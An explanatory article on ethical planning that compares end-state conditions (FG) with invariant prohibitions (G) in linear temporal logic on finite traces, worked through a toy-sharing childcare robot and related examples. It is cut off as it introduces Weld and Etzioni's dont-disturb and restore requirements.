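# When moral values must hold in a plan: end-state conditions and invariant prohibitions in planning logics

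## What is a moral value in a planner, and why does it matter when it must hold?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and computes a sequence of actions that achieves it. There is usually only one goal, such as having a container at the right dock. Ethical planning is a smaller field that borrows most of its methods from automated planning. Its plans must also respect moral values, such as everyone having a fair share, nobody coming to harm and nobody losing what belongs to them.

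Moral values differ in when they must hold. Fair shares have to be in place only once the work is finished, so nobody has a complaint halfway through, when some people are still waiting for theirs. A ban on theft must hold throughout, since a thief who returns the goods before the end of the day has still stolen them. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) expresses both kinds of value in one logical language and tries it out on a robot that hands out toys. Following that example takes some knowledge of the logic and of how planners represent the world.

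### Classical planning

Classical planning is the simplest version of the problem. Its usual notation goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. The basic unit is the fluent, a proposition whose truth can change from one state to the next, such as "the robot is at dock 1". A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and any fluent missing from the set is false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which consist of the fluents it makes true (the add list) and the fluents it makes false (the delete list). *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) gives the result of performing action a in state s as

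γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

Applying an action removes the fluents it deletes from the state, then puts in the fluents it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. A planning task consists of the fluents, the actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of fluents. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It solves the task if every action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the last state contains the goal.

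Carrying out a plan from the initial state produces a history, sometimes called a trace, of the states passed through and the actions that led from each to the next. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) gives an example of a robot that moves containers between three loading docks. The robot starts at dock 3 with nothing on board, drives to dock 1, picks up a container, and drives back to dock 3. These three actions yield a history of four states. The robot is in the same place in the first and last states, and only its cargo has changed.

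Nau lists several strong assumptions that classical planning makes. The world is finite and static, so nothing changes unless its one actor does something. Actions happen one at a time and have no duration. Each action has only one possible result in any state, and the actor always has full information about the current state. Together, these assumptions mean that an initial state and a plan fix a single history, so the plan respects a value if and only if that history does.

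Few real environments are like this. In *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) still defend the models as relatively easy to construct and use, and Nau adds that prediction errors are tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That condition is less reassuring in ethical planning, where the severe consequence may be the breach of an important value.

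*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), the single-agent forerunner of the toy-sharing paper, makes all of these assumptions but lets an action's effects depend on circumstances. For each action and fluent, one formula specifies when the action makes the fluent true and another specifies when it makes the fluent false. If both formulas hold at once, the fluent keeps its truth value. The paper's example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and can clear people out of its way with an air-horn. Sounding the horn always makes *annoyed* true, but it makes *dangerous* true only if the robot is near the operating theatre.

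### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

A classical goal constrains only the last state of a plan. Requirements on earlier states need a language that can express time, usually a descendant of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Computer scientists first used LTL to specify concurrent programs, and its standard semantics assumes that a run never ends, whereas plans are finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi observed that planning researchers had been applying LTL to finite sequences with little discussion of what this changes, and they worked out the finite version, LTLf, in its own right. LTLf is still used, for example to write the safety requirements in *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects.

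The grammar is short:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Xφ | φ U φ

Here p is any fluent, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The two temporal operators are X ("next") and U ("until"). For a history with states numbered 0 to k, the following rules define truth at a point t.

- p is true at t if the state at t contains p.
- ¬φ is true at t if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at t if both φ and ψ are.
- Xφ is true at t if t < k and φ is true at t + 1.
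- φ U ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some point t′, with t ≤ t′ ≤ k, and φ is true at every point from t up to but not including t′.

A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at point 0. Two further operators are abbreviations. Write ⊤ for a formula that is always true. Then

Fφ = ⊤ U φ  and  Gφ = ¬(⊤ U ¬φ)

Fφ means that φ holds at some point from now on. It is the special case of "until" that places no condition on the points before φ holds. Gφ means that φ holds at every point from now on.

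The dock robot's history is a convenient test. Let p be "the robot is at dock 3".

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | dock 3 | dock 1 | dock 1 | dock 3 |
| p | true | false | false | true |
| Xp | false | false | true | false |
| Fp | true | true | true | true |
| Gp | false | false | false | true |

The column for point 0 shows whether the history as a whole satisfies each formula. It satisfies Fp but violates Gp and Xp. Gp fails even though p is true at both ends, because the robot leaves dock 3 in between. At point 3 Gp is true, since p is true there and no later points remain. The "until" formula "the robot is not carrying the container, until it is at dock 1" is also true at point 0 of this history, because the robot reaches dock 1 at point 1 and its cargo space is empty before that.

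The last entry in the row for Xp is false whatever p is, because no point follows point 3. *LeanLTL* (2025) calls this operator the strong next and pairs it with a weak next, which is true in the last state by default. A prohibition written with the strong next, X¬p ("at the next point, not p"), fails in the last state even though there is no next point at which p could hold. A prohibition that means only "if there is a next point, not p there" needs the weak next, which is written ¬Xp in the grammar above. More generally, the weak next of any formula φ is ¬X¬φ.

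Both of Grandi and colleagues' articles misprint the definition of G as Gφ = ¬(⊤ U φ), omitting the negation before φ. The misprinted formula is true when φ never holds, so under it the blood-delivery robot's safety value G¬*dangerous* would require danger in every state. Their worked examples follow the correct definition, so the error is only typographical. The 2022 paper has a second error in its clause for "until", a strict inequality that means φ need not hold at the current point. De Giacomo and Vardi's formal clause for "until" is correct, but their informal explanation of it swaps the two formulas.

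De Giacomo and Vardi also show that LTLf can describe an entire planning task. Preconditions, effects and the rule that anything an action does not affect stays the same all become formulas under G. The goal becomes F*goal*, and a plan exists exactly when some history satisfies all of these formulas. The same notation can therefore express both goals and values.

### Values as formulas

In the framework of Grandi and colleagues, a value is just an LTLf formula, which a history either satisfies or violates. Given a set of values Σ and a history H, they write Sat(Σ, H) for the set of values in Σ that H satisfies, and the planner uses values only through such sets. The blood-delivery robot has two values, never being dangerous and never being annoying. If someone blocks its way in an ordinary corridor and the robot asks them to move before driving on, its history satisfies both values. If it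 sounds the horn instead, its history satisfies the first and violates the second. Grandi and colleagues prove that the time needed to check a given history against a value grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula and the history.

That example uses the fluent *annoyed* because the 2022 language has no formulas for actions, so a value about using the horn has to refer to a fluent that records its use. The 2023 version adds a second kind of basic formula, do(i, a), which is true at a point in a history if agent i performs action a there. It is always false at the last point, because no action follows the last state.

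Treating a value as a formula has two drawbacks. First, a history either satisfies the formula or violates it, and Grandi and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that their system is less able to express values which people tend to satisfy by degree. A robot that sounds its horn once violates the formula just as much as one that sounds it forty times, though an earlier model by Dennis and colleagues, from 2016, can keep track of repeated violations. Second, the formula is evaluated on one history at a time. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that a linear-time logic can require that an action's precondition held whenever the action occurred, but cannot express that the action was possible and nobody took it. So a formula can record that Adam ended up without a toy, but not that the robot could have given him one. Any comparison with what the agent might have done instead has to be made outside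 the formula, for instance by comparing two histories.

The framework leaves the content of the values open. Grandi and colleagues take no position on whether designers should impose the values or the agent should learn them, and they allow for values that are practical or social rather than moral. Their earlier paper includes both "do not leave doors open" and "do not harm humans", which clearly need to be ranked if the two can ever conflict. They also do not restrict the values to one ethical theory, and the two theories they have in mind need a short introduction.

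### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism is the family of views on which an act is right or wrong because of how good its outcome is. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Consequentialism* (2020), consequentialists treat the overall goodness of results as the most basic moral consideration, and they can judge rules and social institutions this way as well as single acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003) defines it as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. Consequentialists still need a separate theory of what makes an outcome good, and a fair distribution of goods could be part of it.

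Deontology is the family of views on which an agent must do some acts, and must not do others, whatever the total outcome. For a classic utilitarian, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, breaking a promise is wrong because of the unhappiness it will cause, and the promise itself has no direct weight. A deontologist can hold that the promise itself binds the agent, even when breaking it would leave everyone slightly better off.

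### The toy-sharing world

The example in the 2023 paper has three agents, a childcare robot called Rob and two children, Adam and Beth, and up to four toys. The fluent Has(i, A) is true when agent i has toy A, so three agents and four toys give 12 fluents. The action Move(i, j, A) is an attempt to move toy A from agent i to agent j. Six ordered pairs of agents and four toys give 24 such actions, plus *skip*, which does nothing. A move succeeds exactly when agent i has toy A and no other agent is trying to take it from i at the same moment. If two agents try to take it at once, the toy stays where it is.

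Having three agents act at the same time departs only mildly from classical planning, as long as a central planner chooses all their actions. Grandi and colleagues call the result a joint plan. The actions are still deterministic and the initial state is still known, so a joint plan, like a classical one, generates exactly one history.

This world has three moral values. Subsistence requires that each child get at least one toy. Property requires that nobody take a toy from someone else, although people may give away their own. Equality requires that the two children have the same number of toys, not counting Rob's.

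Suppose that there are only two toys and Rob has both. In the paper's first plan, Rob gives toy 1 to Adam and then toy 2 to Beth, while the children do nothing. The history has three states and satisfies all three values, although in the middle state Adam has a toy and Beth has none. If equality had to hold in every state, Rob could never hand out the first toy, because he performs one action at a time and nobody else may take his toys. Both children would still have nothing, which satisfies equality but not subsistence. Changing only when equality must hold would therefore make it impossible to satisfy all three values together.

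Suppose instead that Rob gives both toys to Adam, then takes toy 2 back from him and passes it to Beth. The final state is the same as in the previous plan, with one toy each for Adam and Beth, so the plan satisfies subsistence and equality. It violates property, because Rob has moved a toy that was Adam's. The opposite timing mistake would be to check property only at the end, where it would forbid nothing because no one acts in the last state.

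Grandi and colleagues point out "the different temporal characteristics of these values". Subsistence and equality describe a state that must hold at the end of the plan, while property must hold at every point in it. They then call the first two values consequentialist because these describe states of affairs, and property deontological because it forbids certain kinds of action. When a value must hold is a separate question from what makes an act wrong, but in the toy-sharing world the two distinctions happen to group the values in the same way.

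## How does a planning logic require a value to hold at the end?

In the toy-sharing world, the formulas for subsistence and equality all begin with F followed directly by G. Grandi and colleagues write subsistence as two formulas, one for each child, and equality as a third:

FG AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1)

FG AtLeast(toys, Beth, 1)

FG EqShare(toys, {Adam, Beth})

AtLeast and EqShare abbreviate longer formulas about who has which toys in a single state. Only FG specifies when those formulas must hold, and on a finite history it means "in the last state".

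### Counting toys without numbers

The logic has no numbers, so "Adam has at least two toys" has to become a list of the ways in which it could be true. Let ∨ mean "or", and let ⋁ and ⋀ join a whole collection of formulas by "or" and by "and". Then

AtLeast(toys, j, n) = ⋁(I ⊆ toys, |I| = n) ⋀(A ∈ I) Has(j, A)

In words, child j has every toy in some set of n toys. With two toys, AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) is Has(Adam, 1) ∨ Has(Adam, 2), and AtLeast(toys, Adam, 2) is Has(Adam, 1) ∧ Has(Adam, 2). AtLeast(toys, Adam, 0) is always true because the only set of zero toys is the empty set, and it contains no toy that Adam lacks.

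Two children have equal shares if, for some number n, each has at least n toys and neither has n + 1:

EqShare(toys, J) = ⋁(n) ⋀(j ∈ J) (AtLeast(toys, j, n) ∧ ¬AtLeast(toys, j, n + 1))

The paper's notation leaves it unclear whether n can be 0, but 0 must be allowed. In a later example, Rob has the only toy and satisfies equality by keeping it, which leaves both children with none. If n started at 1, two children with no toys would count as unequal.

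These formulas quickly become long. With four toys, "at least two" lists six pairs, and with twenty toys, "at least ten" lists 184,756 sets. Checking time is polynomial in the length of the formula, so checking a formula this long can still be slow.

The table evaluates the formulas on the plan in which Rob starts with both toys, gives toy 1 to Adam and then gives toy 2 to Beth.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 |
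|---|---|---|---|
| Adam has | nothing | toy 1 | toy 1 |
| Beth has | nothing | nothing | toy 2 |
| AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) | false | true | true |
| AtLeast(toys, Beth, 1) | false | false | true |
| EqShare | true | false | true |
| G EqShare | false | false | true |
| FG EqShare | true | true | true |

G EqShare is false at point 0 because the shares become unequal at point 1. It is true at point 2 because the shares are equal there and stay equal. FG EqShare requires only that G EqShare be true at some point, so it is true of the history. The two subsistence formulas are true of the history for the same reason.

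### FG, GF and the last state

Nothing in this depends on toys. Let *last* abbreviate ¬X⊤, "there is no next point". In a history with points 0 to k, X⊤ is true at every point before k and false at k, so *last* is true only at k. For any formula φ, the formulas FGφ, GFφ and F(*last* ∧ φ) are then true of the history exactly when φ is true at k:

- F(*last* ∧ φ) needs a point where *last* and φ are both true, and k is the only candidate.
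- If FGφ is true, φ holds from some point t up to and including k. Conversely, if φ is true at k, then Gφ is true at k, so FGφ is true at 0.
- If GFφ is true, then Fφ is true at k, and since no point follows k, φ must be true at k itself. Conversely, if φ is true at k, then every point has a point at or after it where φ holds, namely k.

De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out this equivalence in 2013 as one of the surprises of LTLf. They conclude that placing "eventually" directly next to "always" achieves nothing in the finite logic, though combining them is still useful when other connectives separate them. The requirement is more explicit in the version with *last* than in FG, and PDDL3, the 2005 version of the standard planning language, simply has an "at end" constraint.

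In *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) give the example that every reviewer will reach a moment after which all the submissions they review will eventually be evaluated. On a finite history, this means only that all of them have been evaluated by the last moment, which Artale and colleagues interpret as a deadline. The inner "eventually" is redundant because there is no later time after the deadline.

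The three formulas all mean different things on infinite histories. Suppose Adam and Beth pass a single toy back and forth forever. GF Has(Adam, 1) is true, since at every point Adam either has the toy or will get it back. FG Has(Adam, 1) is false, since he never keeps it for good. F(*last* ∧ Has(Adam, 1)) is false on every infinite history, including this one, because there is no last point.

De Giacomo and Vardi note that GF expresses a kind of fairness on infinite histories but not on finite ones. For example, if two children take turns with a toy forever, GF Has(Adam, 1) ∧ GF Has(Beth, 1) requires each child to get the toy again and again. On a finite history, the same formula requires both children to have the toy in the last state, which is impossible. Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, give the general form of the problem as GFp ∧ GF¬p, which only an infinite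 history that keeps alternating between p and ¬p can satisfy.

### Why F alone is too weak

A value that must hold at the end of a plan needs FG, because Fφ requires only that φ hold at some point and stays true after φ has been lost. Suppose that Rob has the only toy and gives it to Adam, who gives it to Beth. If the formulas for subsistence and equality began with F instead of FG, this plan would satisfy them all. Adam has a toy at point 1, Beth has one at point 2, and the shares are equal at point 0, when neither child has anything. The plan also respects property, since nobody has taken a toy from anyone. Yet Adam ends up with nothing, and Grandi and colleagues rightly say that with one toy no plan can satisfy all the values.

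F allows each value to hold at a different moment, whereas FG requires them all to hold in the same state. Writing subsistence as two separate FG formulas is therefore safe, because if both are true, both children have a toy at the same time.

F is the better choice for something that only has to happen once. In their 2022 paper, Grandi and colleagues give the blood-delivery robot two desires, F *destination* and F(*destination* ∧ ¬*delayed*). In their model, asking someone to move always makes *delayed* true, and no action makes it false again. If the robot clears its path with the horn, arrives without delay, and then asks a bystander to step aside, the second desire remains satisfied, as it should, because the blood arrived on time. If that desire began with FG, the later request would count as a failure to deliver on time.

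### Taking a toy and putting it back

Now suppose each child starts with one toy. Rob takes Adam's toy and gives it to Beth, then takes it from Beth and gives it back to Adam. Each transfer is a single Move action in the model.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam has | toy 1 | nothing | toy 1 |
| Beth has | toy 2 | toys 1 and 2 | toy 2 |
| Rob's next action | Move(Adam, Beth, 1) | Move(Beth, Adam, 1) | none |

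The last state is identical to the first. A plan in which everyone performs *skip* twice also ends in that state, so the two plans satisfy the same end-state values. If a planner's values all begin with FG, they give no basis for preferring the plan that leaves Adam's toy alone. Neither does scoring a plan by the summed utility of the facts in its last state.

A more elaborate formula after FG would still depend only on the last state. At the last point, Xψ is false whatever ψ is, ψ U χ is true exactly when χ is, and Fψ and Gψ both reduce to ψ. Every temporal operator can therefore be eliminated, leaving a formula about the fluents in the last state. This formula has the same truth value in any two histories that end in the same state. Making it depend on what happened earlier requires adding a fluent to the state that records it.

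Designers usually want an equality requirement to ignore earlier states, but it is less clear that they want this for subsistence. A plan with a hundred states satisfies FG AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) even if Adam has no toy until the last state. This does not matter much with toys, but if the objects were meals, the formula would let a child go hungry until the final state, and few people would accept it as a statement of subsistence.

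### Why an end-state condition cannot forbid an action

The 2023 language can refer to actions directly, through do(i, a), so it is tempting to write a ban on taking Adam's toy as

FG¬do(Rob, Move(Adam, Beth, 1))

Every history satisfies this formula, including the one in which Rob does that, because do(i, a) is always false at the last point and ¬do(i, a) is therefore true there. For the same reason, no history satisfies FG do(i, a), which looks like a duty to perform the action.

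This result depends partly on a numbering convention. When De Giacomo and Vardi encode a planning task in LTLf, they attach each action to the state that it leads to, so the last state records the last action. Under that convention, FG could forbid Rob to finish with a particular action. In the example, it would rule out taking the toy back from Beth but not taking it from Adam earlier, and Rob could get around even that prohibition by adding a *skip* at the end of the plan. The 2023 language can also describe the final action, with F(do(i, a) ∧ X *last*), but this is not a condition on the last state, and it also leaves out everything that happened earlier.

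### Where the plan stops

Whether an end-state value holds also depends on where the plan ends. The plan in which Rob hands one toy to each child can be extended with two more steps, in which Beth gives toy 2 to Adam and Adam gives it back. The result depends on how many of these four actions the plan includes.

| Actions in the plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's toys / Beth's toys | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
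| Subsistence (both children) | violated | violated | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Equality | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

None of the four actions breaches property, since everyone gives away only what they have. A planner that is free to choose the length of its plan can therefore satisfy an end-state value by stopping in a state where the value holds. Making a plan longer does not by itself change whether the value holds at the end. When Grandi and colleagues need to extend a short plan to match a longer one, they add *skip* actions, which leave the last state unchanged as long as all the agents skip.

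LTLf does not cover the time after the last state. According to Bauer and Haslum, the most common approach in planning has been to treat the last state as if it repeated forever and evaluate the formula on the resulting infinite history. They defend this as a natural consequence of the classical assumption that only the actions in the plan change the world. An ordinary planning goal α then becomes FGα, which means that α is true when the plan ends and stays true from then on. They also prove that this method agrees with the finite one on every formula without "next", so it would evaluate subsistence and equality the same way.

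The assumption that everybody leaves the toys where they are after the plan ends is hard to believe of two children. Bauer and Haslum mention a stricter test, under which a plan is valid only if it guarantees the goal no matter what happens afterwards. No plan could pass this test for FG EqShare, because any finite history can continue in a way that makes the shares unequal and keeps them unequal. A plan would pass for F EqShare as soon as the shares were equal once, since nothing that happens later can undo that. The strict test is therefore useless for end-state values, and the lenient test depends on the assumption about the toys.

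How much this matters depends on what the planner does next. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), which extends LTLf to infinite histories, describes planning as a cycle in which the system receives a goal, works out a plan, carries it out and starts again. On that view, goals that a finite history can satisfy make sense. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, calls the bounded horizon "often an unfaithful abstraction", because a robot that reaches its goal will usually carry on towards other goals. He studies plans that never end and must either maintain a goal property indefinitely or visit a goal state infinitely often.

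The difference between those two requirements matters when a robot keeps making new plans. Suppose that Rob makes one plan after another forever, and that every plan satisfies FG EqShare. The children's shares are then equal at the end of each plan, but the next plan may make them unequal until its own last state. Over the whole infinite history, Rob has guaranteed GF EqShare, which means that the children will have equal shares again and again, but not FG EqShare, which means that from some time on their shares will stay equal.

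## How does it forbid something throughout the plan?

A value that must hold throughout a plan begins with G, usually followed by a negation. In the toy-sharing world, property (nobody takes a toy from someone else) is

G ⋀(i ≠ j, j ≠ l, A ∈ toys) ¬do(i, Move(j, l, A))

Here i is the agent who performs the move, j is the agent who would lose toy A, and l is the agent who would get it. The condition i ≠ j limits the prohibition to moving other agents' toys, so each agent can still give away its own. For each of the 24 moves, the formula forbids two of the three agents from performing it, which makes 48 prohibitions joined by "and".

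The formula forbids attempted thefts as well as successful ones. If Rob performs Move(Adam, Beth, 1) when Adam does not have toy 1, nothing moves, but Rob has still violated property. The formula also makes no exception for consent, so Rob violates property even if Adam is happy for him to take the toy.

Let N stand for the long conjunction after G, so N means "nobody is taking a toy". GN is easiest to evaluate by working backwards from the last point. At the last point, GN is true if N is. At any earlier point, GN is true if N is true there and GN is true at the next point. The table shows this evaluation for the plan in which Rob gives both toys to Adam and then moves toy 2 from Adam to Beth.

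| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob's next action | Move(Rob, Adam, 1) | Move(Rob, Adam, 2) | Move(Adam, Beth, 2) | none |
| N | true | true | false | true |
| GN | false | false | false | true |

N is false at point 2, where Rob moves a toy that belongs to Adam. That makes GN false at point 2 and at every point before it, so the history violates property. If Rob instead gives toy 1 to Adam and toy 2 to Beth, he moves only his own toys, so N and GN are true at all three points.

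### Forbidding actions and forbidding states

A prohibition can apply to an action, as in G¬do(i, a), or to a state, as in G¬p. The blood-delivery robot's values, G¬*dangerous* and G¬*annoyed*, both prohibit states. A state prohibition applies however the state comes about, including through someone else's action.

The next table compares two ways of protecting Adam's claim to toy 1. The action prohibition forbids Rob from trying to move toy 1 away from Adam. The state prohibition, G Has(Adam, 1), forbids any state in which Adam doesn't have the toy. Adam starts with toy 1 in every row except the last.

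| What happens | Action prohibition | State prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Rob moves toy 1 from Adam to Beth | violated | violated |
| Beth takes toy 1 while Rob skips | satisfied | violated |
| Adam gives toy 1 to Beth | satisfied | violated |
| Rob and Beth both grab toy 1, so it stays with Adam | violated | satisfied |
| Rob has toy 1 at the start and everyone skips | satisfied | violated |

The property value is an action prohibition that applies to all three agents, so Beth's theft in the second row would violate it, but Adam's gift in the third row would not.

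Prohibiting a state can require an agent to act. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot the norm "Do not injure humans (or allow them to be injured)", which they write as a prohibition on the state of being injured. In one scenario, one of two rooms contains broken glass, and a person in the other room has a probability of 0.125 of changing rooms at each time step. The robot vacuums up the glass, even though doing so damages the robot, because the norm covers the state of being injured. If the norm covered only injuries that the robot inflicts, the robot could leave the glass alone.

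### Safety properties

In computer science, a requirement that something never happen is called a safety property. Lamport (1977) introduced the term in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* and contrasted it with a liveness property, which requires that something happen. In one of his examples, one program puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out, and the number of messages in the buffer must always be between 0 and its capacity, b. Lamport proves this by attaching assertions to points in each program and showing that they hold at the start and that no single step can make them fail, so they hold throughout every execution. The same argument works for the value of property. If a planner never considers moving other people's toys, no single step can violate property, so no plan can.

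Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea precise. Let P be a set of infinite sequences of states, let σᵢ be the first i states of a sequence σ, and let β be any infinite continuation. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

In words, every violation shows up after finitely many states, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.

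On finite histories, this is equivalent to saying that every beginning of a compliant history is compliant. If a beginning of a compliant history violated the requirement, the rest of the history would have repaired the violation. G¬φ passes this test whenever φ describes a single state or a single action, because removing points from the end of a history cannot create a violation. Not every formula that begins with G passes, since GF EqShare is an end-state condition on finite histories.

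End-state conditions fail the test. After Rob gives Adam a toy but before he gives Beth one, the history violates FG EqShare, and his next move repairs it. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) describes how to track such changes while a process is still running. At each point, the history so far either satisfies or violates a formula. That status is permanent if no continuation could change it and temporary otherwise. The next table applies this to the plan in which Rob takes toy 2 back from Adam.

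| History up to point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated |
| Equality | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied |

The violation of property appears at point 3 because a history includes an action only once it includes the state that follows. A planner looking for a fully compliant plan can discard a partial plan as soon as it violates property, whereas a partial plan with unequal shares may still become compliant. The definitions of De Giacomo and colleagues allow for any continuation, even one that no available action could produce, so if all but one of the toys were destroyed, subsistence for both children would still count as only temporarily violated.

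A plan in which every agent skips throughout satisfies every prohibition on any action other than *skip*, and a plan with no actions satisfies even a prohibition on *skip*. Grandi and colleagues (2022) say that there is a moral conflict when no plan satisfies all the values. Action prohibitions alone can never create one, since a plan with no actions satisfies them all. But doing nothing does not satisfy subsistence if Rob starts with all the toys, and it can violate a state prohibition, as the broken glass shows.

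Lamport counts partial correctness as a safety property, and so do Alpern and Schneider. It sounds like an end-state condition, since it requires that a program never stop with the wrong output. Lamport later explained that he arrived at the idea of safety by generalising partial correctness, which Robert Floyd had studied in single-process programs. Partial correctness is a safety property because stopping is an event in their executions, and a program that has stopped cannot go back and correct its output. An LTLf history, by contrast, does not record whether the planner has finished or could still add another action. If stopping were an action in the toy-sharing world, equality could be written as a prohibition on stopping while the shares are unequal, and it would then be a safety property too.

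### The all-or-nothing problem

A planner that cannot undo a breach must still choose its next action. G¬φ provides no basis for that choice, because the formula is already false and stays false regardless of further breaches.

Suppose Adam has all four toys and Beth has none. Neither child will move a toy, so only Rob can act. Grandi and colleagues rank subsistence above property and property above equality, and a lower-ranked value matters only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. Rob has to take one toy from Adam and give it to Beth, because subsistence comes first. He then has to choose whether to take a second toy.

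| Rob's plan | Adam's toys / Beth's toys | Subsistence | Property | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one toy | 3 / 1 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Take two toys | 2 / 2 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

The two plans tie on subsistence and property, so the planner compares them on equality and prefers the one with the second theft. This is strange, because property is supposed to matter more than equality. Rob could also move toys back and forth between the children ten times before leaving each with two, and the planner would rank that plan as highly as the one with two thefts.

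Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a similar problem for robots whose actions have uncertain results. One standard method looks for the policy (a rule for choosing each action) with the highest probability of satisfying all the norms. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner has the norm G *roomsClean*, but people keep making messes and the robot has to stop to recharge. Every policy therefore has zero probability of satisfying the norm, so the method ranks a diligent robot no higher than one that never cleans.

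### Splitting the formula or counting breaches

One repair is to replace a single prohibition with several narrower ones. G(φ ∧ ψ) is equivalent to Gφ ∧ Gψ, so splitting property does not change which plans fully satisfy it, only how the planner compares plans that violate part of it. Subsistence is already split this way, so a plan gets some credit for giving a toy to only one child.

The effect depends on how the designer splits the formula:

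- With one formula per victim, stealing from both children is worse than stealing from one. Rob still takes two toys in the example, because both belong to Adam and the second theft violates nothing new.
- With one formula per toy, Rob stops after taking one. However, once he has taken a toy, he can take the same toy again at no extra cost.
- With one formula per time step, Rob also stops after one theft, since he can move only one toy at a time. Thefts by two agents at the same moment count as one.

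Splitting by time step also requires a maximum plan length, which determines how many formulas the designer must write. The formula for point t should apply the weak next operator t times, so that a plan that ends before point t does not violate it.

The other repair is to count breaches directly, which takes the comparison outside the logic. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) defines a trace's "level of unsafety" by the points that would have to be removed for the rest to satisfy the rule. For G¬p, these are exactly the points where p is true. The measure therefore reflects duration, so a single breach that lasts for ten points is as bad as ten separate breaches of one point each. Counting occurrences is more natural for actions. One definition that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* covers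 both cases with the total time spent in unsafe states and the number of unsafe transitions.

Counting breaches keeps one useful feature of a safety property, since extending a plan can never reduce the count. But if the count includes everybody's thefts, it favours a plan in which Rob steals one toy to stop Beth stealing two, whereas a prohibition addressed only to Rob would forbid him to steal at all.

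Kasenberg and Scheutz count the time steps at which a norm is suspended and weight each by that norm's weight. Their robot may suspend a norm at any time step, for a penalty equal to the weight. Keeping the rooms clean has weight 1, and avoiding damage to the robot has weight 200. If a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps, the robot waits, suspending the cleanliness norm for those steps. Penalties shrink by a factor of 0.99 with each step, so the total for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, far less than 200.

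This discounting keeps the total cost finite when the robot runs forever, but it also gives later breaches less weight. Leaving a room dirty forever has a total cost of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In another scenario, the robot warns someone about broken glass and then leaves it on the floor permanently, because vacuuming it up would cost 200. Without discounting, the cost of the dirty room would eventually exceed 200, and the robot would do better to clean it. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether discounting future wrongs is valid. Discounting is unnecessary in a finite plan, since the total cost is finite anyway.

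A designer can also keep the strict prohibition and count breaches only when no plan can satisfy it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for vehicles. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If none exists, for example because another driver has broken a traffic rule, a second planner minimises the violations in order of priority. Its measure penalises every violation but can also penalise some trajectories that break no rule.

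### Prohibitions that are already violated at the start

No plan can satisfy G¬p if p is true in the initial state. Every plan's history begins with that state at point 0, and G¬p requires p to be false there. Prohibitions on actions avoid this problem because a history contains only the actions in the plan.

The blood-delivery robot could easily have this problem. Sounding the horn makes *annoyed* true, and no action in the model makes it false again. If each new plan starts from the state in which the last one ended, sounding the horn once makes G¬*annoyed* impossible to satisfy in every later plan. After that, the value gives the robot no reason to ask people to move instead of using the horn.

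Counting the points where *annoyed* is true does not help, because it is true at every point of every plan, so the count would only favour shorter plans. If an action such as an apology could make *annoyed* false, counting would favour performing it as early as possible. A designer who only wants to stop the robot from making things worse needs a requirement that compares later states with the initial one.

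## What requirements lie between "at the end" and "never"?

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) defines two requirements that compare later states with the initial one. Weld and Etzioni were worried about agents that do damage while carrying out an order. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, some tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a program frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. The steamroller has to be on the highway while the robot works, so it is a problem only if it is still there afterwards. The files can't be recovered, so the program should never delete them.

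### Leaving things as they were

A condition C can contain a variable, as in "file f exists", and then it has one instance for each file.

- dont-disturb(C) requires every instance of C that is true in the initial state to be true after every action.
- restore(C) requires every instance of C that is true in the initial state to be true after the last action, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

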